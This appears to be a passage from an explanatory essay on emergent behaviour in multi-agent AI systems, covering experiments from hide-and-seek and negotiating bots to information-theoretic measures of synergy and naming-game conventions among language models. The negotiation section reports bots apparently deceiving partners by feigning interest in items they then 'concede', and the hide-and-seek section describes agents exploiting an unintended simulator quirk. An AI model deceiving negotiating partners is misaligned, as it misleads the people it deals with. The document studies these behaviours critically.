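Cadet and colleagues then gave all the clues to a single agent, and most models solved every puzzle. This suggests that the agents in successful pairs could already do the reasoning, and that talking elicited this ability by supplying the missing facts. The result still matters to anyone who relies on the pair, because two agents that are each harmless or useless alone may become capable when they can talk.

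Alice and Bob know that they need each other, but the agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) are not told that their information differs. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that one town lies across a bridge, that another lies through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails up the hill, though the hill also has a driveway. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam is about to release water, the third that a fire has stopped a truck, and the fourth that the truck was heading for the tunnel. Together these facts point to the hill.

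Li and colleagues measured accuracy before discussion, after discussion and with all the facts in every agent's hands. On the tasks they used to check the design, GPT-4.1 scored 0.8, 23.3 and 73.3 per cent respectively. The share of the possible gain that discussion achieved was therefore

(23.3 − 0.8) / (73.3 − 0.8) = 0.31.

The same calculation gives 0.54 for groups of people, who scored 12.5, 38.5 and 60.4 per cent. On the full set of 65 tasks, 15 models averaged 30.1 per cent after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with complete information, so testing only the group would have badly underrated its members. Larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they seldom asked what the others knew.

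Sometimes agents need each other because each lacks a tool the other has. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four tasks. In one, both agents saw the same grid, but one could place only crosses and the other only noughts. The pairs succeeded in 73 per cent of conversations on this task and in 60.5 per cent of all 400 conversations. Adding instructions on how to avoid common failures of collaboration raised overall success to 70.5 per cent without changing the model's weights. Some of the ability to cooperate was evidently already latent in the model, and the prompt brought it out.

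To show that interaction created an ability, researchers would have to find that a pair of agents outperforms a single agent with all the clues, all the tools and as much computing time as the two together. Outperforming each member working alone is a much weaker test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that OpenAI's agents had reached milestones they could not have reached on their own, which meets only the weaker test.

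### Hide-and-seek

In two well-known cases from before ChatGPT, the agents interacted during training. Their weights were therefore changing, so the third premise of the sceptic's argument does not hold in either case.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither side was rewarded for touching objects. The seekers could not move during the first part of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Each side learned against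 opponents that were also improving, and six strategies appeared in turn.

| Strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | After about 25 million episodes |
| Seekers use a ramp to get over the shelter wall | After another 75 million |
| Hiders put the ramps out of reach or lock them | After another 10 million |
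| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | After 380 million in total |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can use them | Later, in response |

The researchers had expected the defence against ramps to be the last strategy to emerge. Surfing was possible only because their simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it, and OpenAI said it hadn't known its environment supported some of these strategies.

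Training rewarded staying hidden, and nobody specified shelters or rewarded them directly. Shelter-building is therefore a side effect of training, in which the opponents probably played an essential part. OpenAI also trained agents without the game, rewarding them for reaching situations they had seldom visited, and these agents moved objects around in what looked like an undirected way. This is evidence for the role of competition, but it is not conclusive, because the comparison removed the opponents and changed the reward at the same time. Scale also mattered, since agents did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allowed when the training algorithm learned from smaller batches of experience.

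The hide-and-seek hiders learned to build shelters through interaction during training, and their weights then stored the skill. A trained hider with fixed weights should need very little from a live opponent to build a shelter, because hiders build while the seekers are immobile. The skill was also narrow. On new tasks such as building to a plan, the hide-and-seek agents often did better than agents trained from scratch, but they did not learn dramatically faster, and OpenAI concluded that they couldn't readily use their construction skills elsewhere.

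*AgentGarten* (2026) repeated the game with one hider, one seeker and a pretrained model that reflects on each game and revises a written playbook. The agents reached tool-use strategies like those of 2019 without the long trial-and-error phase. The paper attributes this partly to the model's general prior knowledge, which may well include the 2019 experiment, since many websites have described it. A game with an unfamiliar object, or with a physical rule that no published account mentions, would better test whether the agents learned anything from competing.

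### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate the people in 5,808 negotiations. One copy then practised against another, using reinforcement learning to raise its score.

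The researchers found that when they updated both copies, the bots drifted away from human language. To prevent this, they kept the partner's weights fixed and had the learner imitate people again for one round after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. Their paper mentions the drift only briefly and covers tactics in more detail, including apparent deceit. A bot would show interest in items that were worthless to it and later "compromise" by giving them up. In the paper's example, the bot values only the two hats. It asks for everything except the ball, is refused, then offers to settle for the hats and gets the maximum score. Facebook stressed that its researchers had not programmed this behaviour. The example doesn't prove deceit, because a bot that had only learned to ask for a lot and then retreat would write the same messages.

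The tactics fitted the training closely and were less successful with people. The strongest version, which also simulated possible continuations before each message, reached a deal in 94 per cent of its negotiations with the imitation model but only 57 per cent with people. It tended to rephrase the same demand, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

The press also covered the drift. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) reported that the company had abandoned an experiment after two programs appeared to chat in a language only they understood. The newspaper later amended the article to stress that the researchers had not acted out of fear. Other coverage was more alarmist, and The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked an Australian broadcaster for announcing an "artificial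 intelligence emergency". Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. In some early experiments, the team had rewarded the bots for reaching their goal but not for using good English. It stopped those experiments because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and then used established techniques to keep them to English.

The drift was therefore a side effect of training two models on each other with a reward that did not depend on their English. Keeping one model fixed and adding more human examples together prevented most of it, but the published results don't show how much each change contributed.

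It is less clear whether the bots had a language. In the widely shared transcript, one of them repeats "to me" over and over. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that repeating a word five times could mean wanting five of an item, and The Independent reported that some of these exchanges ended in a deal. Pairing each bot with one from another training run could have tested this. If the original two had developed a private code, each should have bargained worse with its new partner, which would have had no chance to learn it.

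## Measuring whether a group is more than its members

A group can do better than its members even if they never interact. If one agent solves a task 10 per cent of the time, and the agents' failures are independent, ten agents working separately will produce at least one solution with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

Voting has a similar effect. If eleven independent agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If a company reports that its team of ten agents solves half of the problems in a test, while a lone agent solves a tenth, the improvement may not come from teamwork, because ten agents working separately might have solved more.

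Calculations like these are null models, which describe what the data would look like if interaction had no effect. The simple formulas often set the wrong standard because real agents are rarely independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if all eleven always give the same answer, their vote is right only 60 per cent of the time. Problems also differ in difficulty. A lone agent that averages 10 per cent may always solve one problem in ten and never solve the others, in which case ten attempts are no better than one. A team that solved 30 per cent of those problems would have done better than its members alone, despite falling far short of the 65 per cent the formula predicts. A safer baseline is to run the same agents separately on the same problems and pool their actual answers.

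A group's accuracy also depends on how it pools its members' answers. One correct answer among ten is useful only if somebody can recognise it, for example by running a program's tests. Voting doesn't require this, but when agents are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single agent. If eleven independent agents are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time.

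Success rates show whether a group outperforms its pooled members, but not how the members' contributions fit together. Some researchers have used information theory to study this.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about an outcome Y, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning X, then

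I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are independent, so it picks up relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss. But it can't show how the information is distributed among several sources. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who sends an encrypted letter and another explaining how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals anything alone. If she had written the same message unencrypted in both letters, either would have been enough. In both cases the two letters together convey the whole message, so their joint mutual information with it is the same.

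Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate such cases, known as partial information decomposition. Information about an outcome is redundant if either source provides it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. For two sources,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

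I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂.

Researchers can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. They need a further rule to fix one of the unknowns, and usually choose redundancy. The minimum rule sets it equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). (Williams and Beer's own version takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome and then averages. It gives the same results in the examples below.)

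A staircase light with a switch at each end works like an XOR gate, because it is on when exactly one switch is up. If two people set the switches by tossing fair coins, the light is on half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is on. If you look at only one switch, the light is still equally likely to be on or off, but you can work out its state from both, so the whole bit is synergistic.

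A vault that opens only if two people both turn their keys is an AND gate. If each decides by tossing a coin, the vault opens a quarter of the time, and the uncertainty about whether it opens is 0.81 bits. If the first key is not turned, the vault stays shut and no uncertainty remains. If the first key is turned, the vault is equally likely to open or stay shut, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.50 bits, so each key carries 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits of information about the vault. Under the minimum rule, these 0.31 bits are redundant, neither key has any unique information, and the other 0.50 bits are synergistic.

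| How the outcome depends on the two sources | Total (bits) | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources are copies of it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The first source is a copy and the second is irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

### Three tests for groups that change over time

When agents interact over many rounds, the outcome to predict is what the group does next. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) call a feature of a whole system emergent if it predicts the system's future in a way that no individual part does. A flock's average position is a candidate. Because it is computed from the birds' positions, it can't contain more information than all of them together, but it may contain more than any one of them. Riedl and Rosas recommend three tests based on this idea for groups of AI agents,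 and also apply the idea to human–AI pairs.

Emergence capacity is the most general test, because it doesn't require a researcher to guess which feature of the group might be emergent. For every pair of agents, the researcher calculates how much synergistic information the two current states carry about the pair's joint next state, then takes the median over all pairs. The test is based on a theorem by Rosas and colleagues that a system has an emergent feature exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about its future. But the theorem covers synergy among any number of parts, so a test of pairs can miss some of it. For example, if a light is on whenever an odd number of three switches is up, no two switches carry any information about it, and the test would find nothing.

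The unique-information test starts from a particular group feature V and checks whether V carries information about the system's future that no single part carries:

Un(V now; X later | X now) > 0,

where X stands for the states of all the parts. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous of the three, but it requires the joint statistics of the whole system, which are hard to estimate for more than a few agents.

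The practical criterion avoids this problem by using only two variables at a time:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(Xₙ now; V later)].

If Ψ is above zero, V predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of the parts can explain. Rosas and colleagues proved that this is sufficient for emergence, and *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of the approach, notes that the result holds however redundancy is defined. Rosas and colleagues tested the criterion on collisions between self-sustaining patterns in the Game of Life, on a 15-by-15 grid. The types of pattern present before a collision carried 0.99 bits of information about the types present afterwards. Ψ was 0.58, so the separate contributions of the 225 cells added up to about 0.41 bits.

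The practical criterion has a known bias against groups whose members resemble each other, because it subtracts shared information once for every member that carries it. A negative result is therefore inconclusive. For example, if ten agents all carry the same 0.2 bits about a group variable that has 1 bit of uncertainty, the criterion subtracts 2 bits, so Ψ can't be higher than −1, however much synergy the group has.

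Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, encountered this bias in schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish. The fish were plainly schooling, but Ψ for the centre of the school averaged −0.01. After the researchers added back the information that all ten fish shared, it rose to 0.98. Their correction requires a definition of redundancy (they used the minimum rule), and the result depends on that choice. The correction can also change which behaviour looks most emergent. In a simulated flock, the uncorrected score was highest for a loose flock that kept forming and dissolving, while the fully corrected score was highest for a rigid flock that circled around its centre.

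### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used emergence capacity and the practical criterion to study language models playing a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent is told only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many other players there are.

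Agents that all behave alike tend to get stuck. If the target is 137 and all ten keep halving the range of possible guesses, they end up alternating between 13 each, which makes 130, and 14 each, which makes 140. They could reach 137 if seven chose 14 and three chose 13, but they cannot discuss who should choose which. Groups of people solve the game reliably by falling into different roles. In a preliminary round of 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Riedl found that each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

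The main experiment had three conditions, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended the halving strategy. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third condition combined personas with an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Riedl calls this a theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds. One agent in this condition explained that if somebody else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

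For each agent, Riedl measured how far its guess was from an equal share of the target (13.7 in the example above). The group variable V was the total error. He sorted the values of each measure into only two categories, because short games provide too little data for finer ones, and compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same games. He also measured how much information any three agents together provided about the group's next error. In the table, a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

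| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above its shuffled baseline (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups that individually passed the emergence-capacity test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the next error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The tiny p-values reflect the number of groups more than the size of the effect. After Riedl removed time trends, the median score on the practical criterion was 0.07 bits above the shuffled baseline, while the group error itself contained about 1 bit. At least a quarter of the groups scored below their baseline. Only 3.5 per cent of groups passed this test individually, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. The evidence is therefore a slight tendency across hundreds of groups, and one can't confidently call any particular group emergent.

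The agents that thought about others were the most coordinated, but they had the least synergy on the emergence-capacity test. The behaviour of three agents together predicted the group's next error well, but no better than the behaviour of the best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents had aligned with each other through the shared feedback, and that their stability didn't depend on complex three-way relationships. They also differed more consistently in their guesses than agents in the other conditions, with some tending to guess high and others low. The mix of personas in a group made no detectable difference.

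The success rates of GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl estimates that each increased the benefit of the other by 27 per cent. This makes sense because agents in the game have to pursue the same total while making different guesses. A further analysis suggested that the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy, but the result was borderline (p = 0.053).

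The experiment also doesn't show that a group can do something a single agent can't, and Riedl makes no such claim. Being in a group made the task harder, because one agent allowed to name the whole total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range.

Riedl's results are nonetheless evidence that a group can develop structure, with lasting differences between agents that complement each other. In the third condition, however, the designer more or less requested these differences by suggesting in the prompt that others might be playing roles such as guessing higher or lower, and by telling each agent to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Nobody specified which agent should guess high, so the particular arrangement may have come from the interaction. The plain condition is better evidence that synergy can arise without such a request, but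 its agents showed little alignment towards the goal.

### Robustness checks and other models

Riedl repeated the analysis with different ways of estimating information, different numbers of categories, and data from only the early rounds. The early-round check matters because a group that fails keeps playing, so it has more time to develop complicated patterns than a group that wins quickly. When the analysis used only the first ten rounds, the practical criterion was significant only for agents that thought about others (p = 0.028).

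He also compared the real agents with simulated ones that mechanically halve the range. Simulated groups win only when the target is divisible by the number of players. Their agents react to feedback but never adjust to one another, so subtracting their behaviour should better isolate any coordination among the real agents. The practical criterion remained positive overall, with a median of 0.11.

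The results for emergence capacity were less robust. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed linear time trends, the plain and persona conditions passed and the third condition failed. When he subtracted the simulated agents' behaviour instead, only the third condition passed. Riedl regards the simulated agents as the stricter comparison and attributes the third condition's earlier failure to sparse data. That is reasonable, but it means the plain condition's synergy, which looked strong in the main analysis, may be mostly a shared reaction to feedback.

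Four other models played 100 games in each condition.

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: persona and thinking about others | Practical criterion, in the same order (p-values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 0.011, 0.233, 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.002, 0.001, 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.215, < 0.001, < 0.001 |
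| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.052, 0.010, < 0.001 |

Having different agents isn't enough for a group to succeed. With the smallest model, agents differed measurably from one another in at least 80 per cent of groups in every condition, but they mostly kept overshooting in one direction and then the other. The three larger models succeeded more often with personas than without them. Adding an instruction to think about others made little further difference to Llama 70B and reduced Qwen3's success rate from 71 to 58 per cent.

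Qwen3, the only reasoning model of the four, had an unusual problem. An agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then keep looking for a whole number in between. The feedback made sense only if the other agents had changed their guesses. Some agents realised this but still couldn't settle on a number. Riedl had to add an instruction to the prompt for agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once, so the comparison with the other models isn't exact. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the experiment covers a single game.

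### How much depends on the definition

Researchers have proposed at least 19 ways to calculate redundancy or its counterparts, and Liardi and colleagues found no consensus on which is best. The choice changes the result even for an example as simple as the AND gate. Riedl and Rosas work through that example using a definition of synergy as the most information one could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either source alone. In the vault example, this could be done by announcing whether the two people made the same choice. If their choices differed, the vault is shut; if they matched, it is equally likely to be open or shut. The announcement leaves an average of 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so the synergy is 0.31 bits, compared with 0.50 under the minimum rule.

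Such disagreements could matter a great deal for groups of agents. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, get a 0 or a 1, and repeat that number forever without interacting. Over many runs, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about their next pair of numbers, and each agent's current number removes 1 bit. Intuitively, each agent has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. But the minimum rule treats 1 bit as redundant because the agents carry equal amounts of information, even though it is about different things. This leaves nothing unique to either agent, so the remaining bit has to count as synergy, and two agents that have never interacted would score highly on emergence capacity.

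*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticised Williams and Beer's measure on these grounds and proposed an alternative that satisfies the identity axiom. Under this axiom, if an outcome is simply a copy of two sources, they share only as much information about it as they share with each other, which is zero for the two coin-tossing agents. However, *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no general decomposition can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's requirements while keeping every quantity non-negative. Some researchers would rather give up the axiom. Liardi and colleagues explain that relabelling the four possible pairs of numbers as A, B, C and D changes no probabilities, but it is then no longer obvious that the two agents' information concerns different things.

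Riedl checked his results with a second measure of redundancy, but both measures were versions of the minimum rule, and both would show a bit of synergy between the coin-tossing agents. Riedl and Rosas now advise researchers to choose a second measure from a different family, so that the two can give conflicting results.

The practical criterion doesn't depend on the definition of redundancy, but it too can give a positive result for agents that never interact. Let V be the sum of the two agents' numbers, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Since the sum never changes, its current value carries all 1.5 bits about its next value. Each agent's number carries 0.5 bits, so

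Ψ = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The calculation is correct. The sum does depend on both numbers jointly, but the dependence comes from adding them, and the persistence comes from each agent repeating itself. If the researcher had chosen the first agent's number as V, Ψ would have been zero, so the result depends on the choice of group variable as well as on the agents. Riedl tried an alternative to the group error, and Rosas and colleagues stress that emergence is always relative to how the system is divided into parts.

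Persistence within each agent, or autocorrelation, is probably the most serious of these problems for language models, because an agent that sees its own earlier guesses is likely to stay near them. Shuffling doesn't necessarily solve it. Riedl's block shuffle moves all the agents' rounds together in short blocks, which disrupts each agent's habits as well as any coordination between agents. If the real data score higher than the shuffled data, either habits or coordination could be the reason. An alternative is to form artificial groups of agents from different games and measure each agent's guesses relative to its own target. Each agent would keep its habits but could not have adjusted to the others in its group. This is close to the counterfactual test with recorded messages.

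A full analysis is impractical for larger groups. Two sources have four kinds of information and three have 18, because information may be shared, for example, between one source and a combination of the other two. By Williams and Beer's count, eight sources have more than 5 × 10²². Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit at about five sources. Researchers who study ten agents can therefore measure only pairs, triplets or the overall balance between synergy and redundancy, and may miss patterns that only the whole group produces. Estimates of mutual information from short runs also tend to be too high, and these errors accumulate in synergy because it is calculated by subtracting several such estimates from each other.

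### Synergy by design

Even a perfect measurement of synergy wouldn't show that a behaviour was undesigned. An XOR gate has the maximum possible synergy for its two inputs, and engineers design it that way. The sender of the encrypted letter also intended the synergy, because it kept her message secret from anyone who intercepted only one envelope.

Rosas and colleagues wrote a similar rule for a group of any size. Each member is a 0 or a 1, and at every step the group changes to a new arrangement. The arrangement is random except that, with a chosen probability, the number of 1s stays even if it was even and odd if it was odd. No member's state predicts anything about the next step, but the group's parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) predicts its own future. They treat this as an extreme form of emergence, in which a collective property persists without affecting any individual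 member. The property meets their definition, which concerns prediction, but it isn't interaction-emergent because they specified it themselves in a single equation, even though the sequence of 0s and 1s would look the same if nobody had planned it.

A pattern can also come from interaction without synergy. In the endless exchange of thanks described earlier, either copy's latest message is enough to predict what both will write next, so their information is redundant. Similarly, when all the members of a group have come to use the same word for something, hearing one of them is enough to know what the others will say, even if they could only have arrived at that word by talking to each other. Under Riedl and Rosas's synergy criterion, such an agreement might not qualify as emergent, although no member could have produced it alone.

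## Shared conventions in groups of language models

A convention is a shared way of doing something that works because others do it too, even though another way would have worked as well. Driving on the left is one example, and a word that a whole group has come to use is another. The standard model of how conventions arise without anyone imposing them is the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and try to use the same name for an object. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play this game. Each group settled on a single name, and some groups consistently favoured a particular name even though their members had shown no preference for it individually.

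### How a chance lead grows

*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes the simplest version of the game. Each agent starts with an empty list of names. Each round pairs a randomly chosen speaker and hearer. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds the name to its list.

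Suppose agents 1 and 2 know only the name A, while agents 3 and 4 know only B. The table shows one possible game. Its last column gives the probability, calculated from the rules, that the whole group will end up with A.

| Round | Event | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A | A | B | B | 50% |
| 1 | Agent 1 says A to agent 3, which adds it | A | A | A, B | B | 69% |
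| 2 | Agent 3 happens to pick A and says it to agent 2; both keep only A | A | A | A | B | 83% |
| 3 | Agent 4 says B to agent 1, which adds it | A, B | A | A | B | 69% |
| 4 | Agent 2 says A to agent 4, which adds it | A, B | A | A | A, B | 87% |
| 5 | Agent 1 happens to pick A and says it to agent 4; both keep only A | A | A | A | A | 100% |

Luck mattered in rounds 2 and 5. If agent 1 had picked B in round 5, it and agent 4 would both have kept only B, and the group would have been back at two against two. But A's lead also improved its chances, because undecided agents were more likely to meet an agent that used A. Once all the agents have only A, none can pick B again.

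For large groups in which anyone can meet anyone, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*, give equations for the shares of agents that know only A (n_A), only B (n_B) or both (n_AB). In the standard game, these are

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB

n_AB = 1 − n_A − n_B.

In the equation for A, the first term is the loss when an A-only agent hears B from a B-only agent and becomes undecided. The second is the gain when two undecided agents meet and settle on A. The third is the net gain from meetings between A-only and undecided agents. Three out of four of these meetings produce agreement on A, and the rest leave both agents undecided.

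Subtracting one equation from the other, as Castelló, Baronchelli and Loreto (2009) do in *Consensus and ordering in language dynamics*, shows what happens to a lead:

d(n_A − n_B)/dt = n_AB (n_A − n_B).

Either name's lead grows as long as some agents are undecided, meaning that they know both names. If 40 per cent of agents know only A, 30 per cent know only B and 30 per cent know both, A's ten-point lead initially grows by three points over as many interactions as there are agents. The two names can balance, with about 18 per cent of agents on each side and 65 per cent undecided, but even a tiny lead upsets the balance. The equations treat A and B identically, so over many games each should win about half the time.

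### Language models agree on a name

In the version that Ashery and colleagues gave to language models, both agents choose at the same time from a fixed list of ten letters. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. Before every choice, the software adds the agent's last five encounters to its context, including both agents' choices and the points. It also shuffles the list so that position doesn't favour any letter. The prompt describes a two-player game and instructs the model to maximise its own points, without mentioning a group or a change of partner. Agents earn nothing for agreement beyond their own pair.

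The researchers tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group had 24 copies of one model. Agents choosing at random among ten letters would match a tenth of the time, and early success rates were low. Several letters remained about equally popular for a while, then one quickly displaced the others. Groups of every model except Llama 2 reached agreement by population round 15, with each agent playing once or twice per round on average. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The larger groups needed about as many population rounds as the smaller ones.

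### Preferences that single agents don't show

The letters were not interchangeable. Some won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Individual agents' preferences explain part of this. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and their groups also settled on A. But Claude and Llama 2 agents with no memory showed no significant preference among the ten letters of the main experiment, and groups of these models still favoured some letters.

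Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause by reducing the list to Q and M.

| Model | First choices that were M, with no memory | Games that ended with M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split. Llama 3 agents, if anything, leaned towards Q at first, although their groups always settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, because two evenly matched names would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. Not every pair of names had a clear favourite. The preprint *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that with Llama 3, X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 games, but F beat J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

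The preference appeared once agents had earlier encounters to remember. In their second encounter, Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a name that had just succeeded (99.4 per cent of the time) and dropped one that had just failed (97.3 per cent). This rule alone can't produce agreement, because if one agent plays Q and the other plays M, each switches to the other's name and the group has as many of each as before. The balance must therefore shift through departures from the rule, especially in how agents respond to longer histories.

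These responses favoured M over Q. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next with a probability of 84.8 per cent. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next with a probability of only 45.1 per cent. Without a bias, the two probabilities would have been equal. By the third encounter, the average probability of choosing M was 56.3 per cent. Agents then met M more often, succeeded with it more often and had more reason to keep it. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias.

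### Committed minorities

A group can also change its convention if some members refuse to go along with it. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) added to the two-name model some agents that always use A, whatever they hear. If everyone else starts with B, a small committed minority wins some agents over, but most continue to know only B. When the committed share passes just under 10 per cent, the share of agents that know only B drops abruptly from about 65 per cent to zero. Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25 per cent.

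Ashery and colleagues started groups of language models in full agreement on one name, then introduced agents that always used the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

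With Llama 3.1, a group that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without outside pressure. With Llama 2, replacing M took a committed majority. How hard a convention is to replace therefore depends on the name as well as the number of opponents.

The figures for different models aren't strictly comparable. Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and the researchers ran each Llama 3 test three times instead of ten. For the other models, the new name had to take over within 30 population rounds. Some of the minorities that failed might have succeeded with more time, because in the model of Xie and colleagues even a minority below the tipping point eventually wins in a finite group, although the wait grows exponentially with the group's size.

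### The effect of group size

Four researchers then examined how these biases change as a group grows. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, include all three authors of the earlier paper (Flint and Ashery are the same person). Calling a language model for every move is too expensive with thousands of agents, so the researchers limited the game to two words and recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory. An encounter between two agents has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five encounters has

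1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

possible states. In the simulations, agents looked up their probabilities in this table. The results closely matched those of games with live models.

Flint and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 on 11 pairs of words chosen for their sensitivity to social bias. In groups of 24, interaction amplified some of the agents' initial preferences. For example, GPT-4o and Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose it even more often. Interaction also created preferences, since single agents were neutral between "White" and "African" but groups favoured "African". It reversed other preferences, and agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" usually agreed on "gay". The naming game with a fixed individual bias predicts only amplification.

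The words refer to nothing in the game, so these choices reveal little about how a model would treat the people the words describe. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for a gap between individual preferences and the group's choice, which is different from a conflict with human values.

Larger groups make more predictable choices. GPT-4o groups that reached agreement chose "African" over "White" in 59.9 per cent of games with 3 agents, 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all games with 1,000. Most of the increase came between 10 and 100 agents. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word a group prefers. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so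 a developer who tested only pairs and trios would have drawn the wrong conclusion about larger groups.

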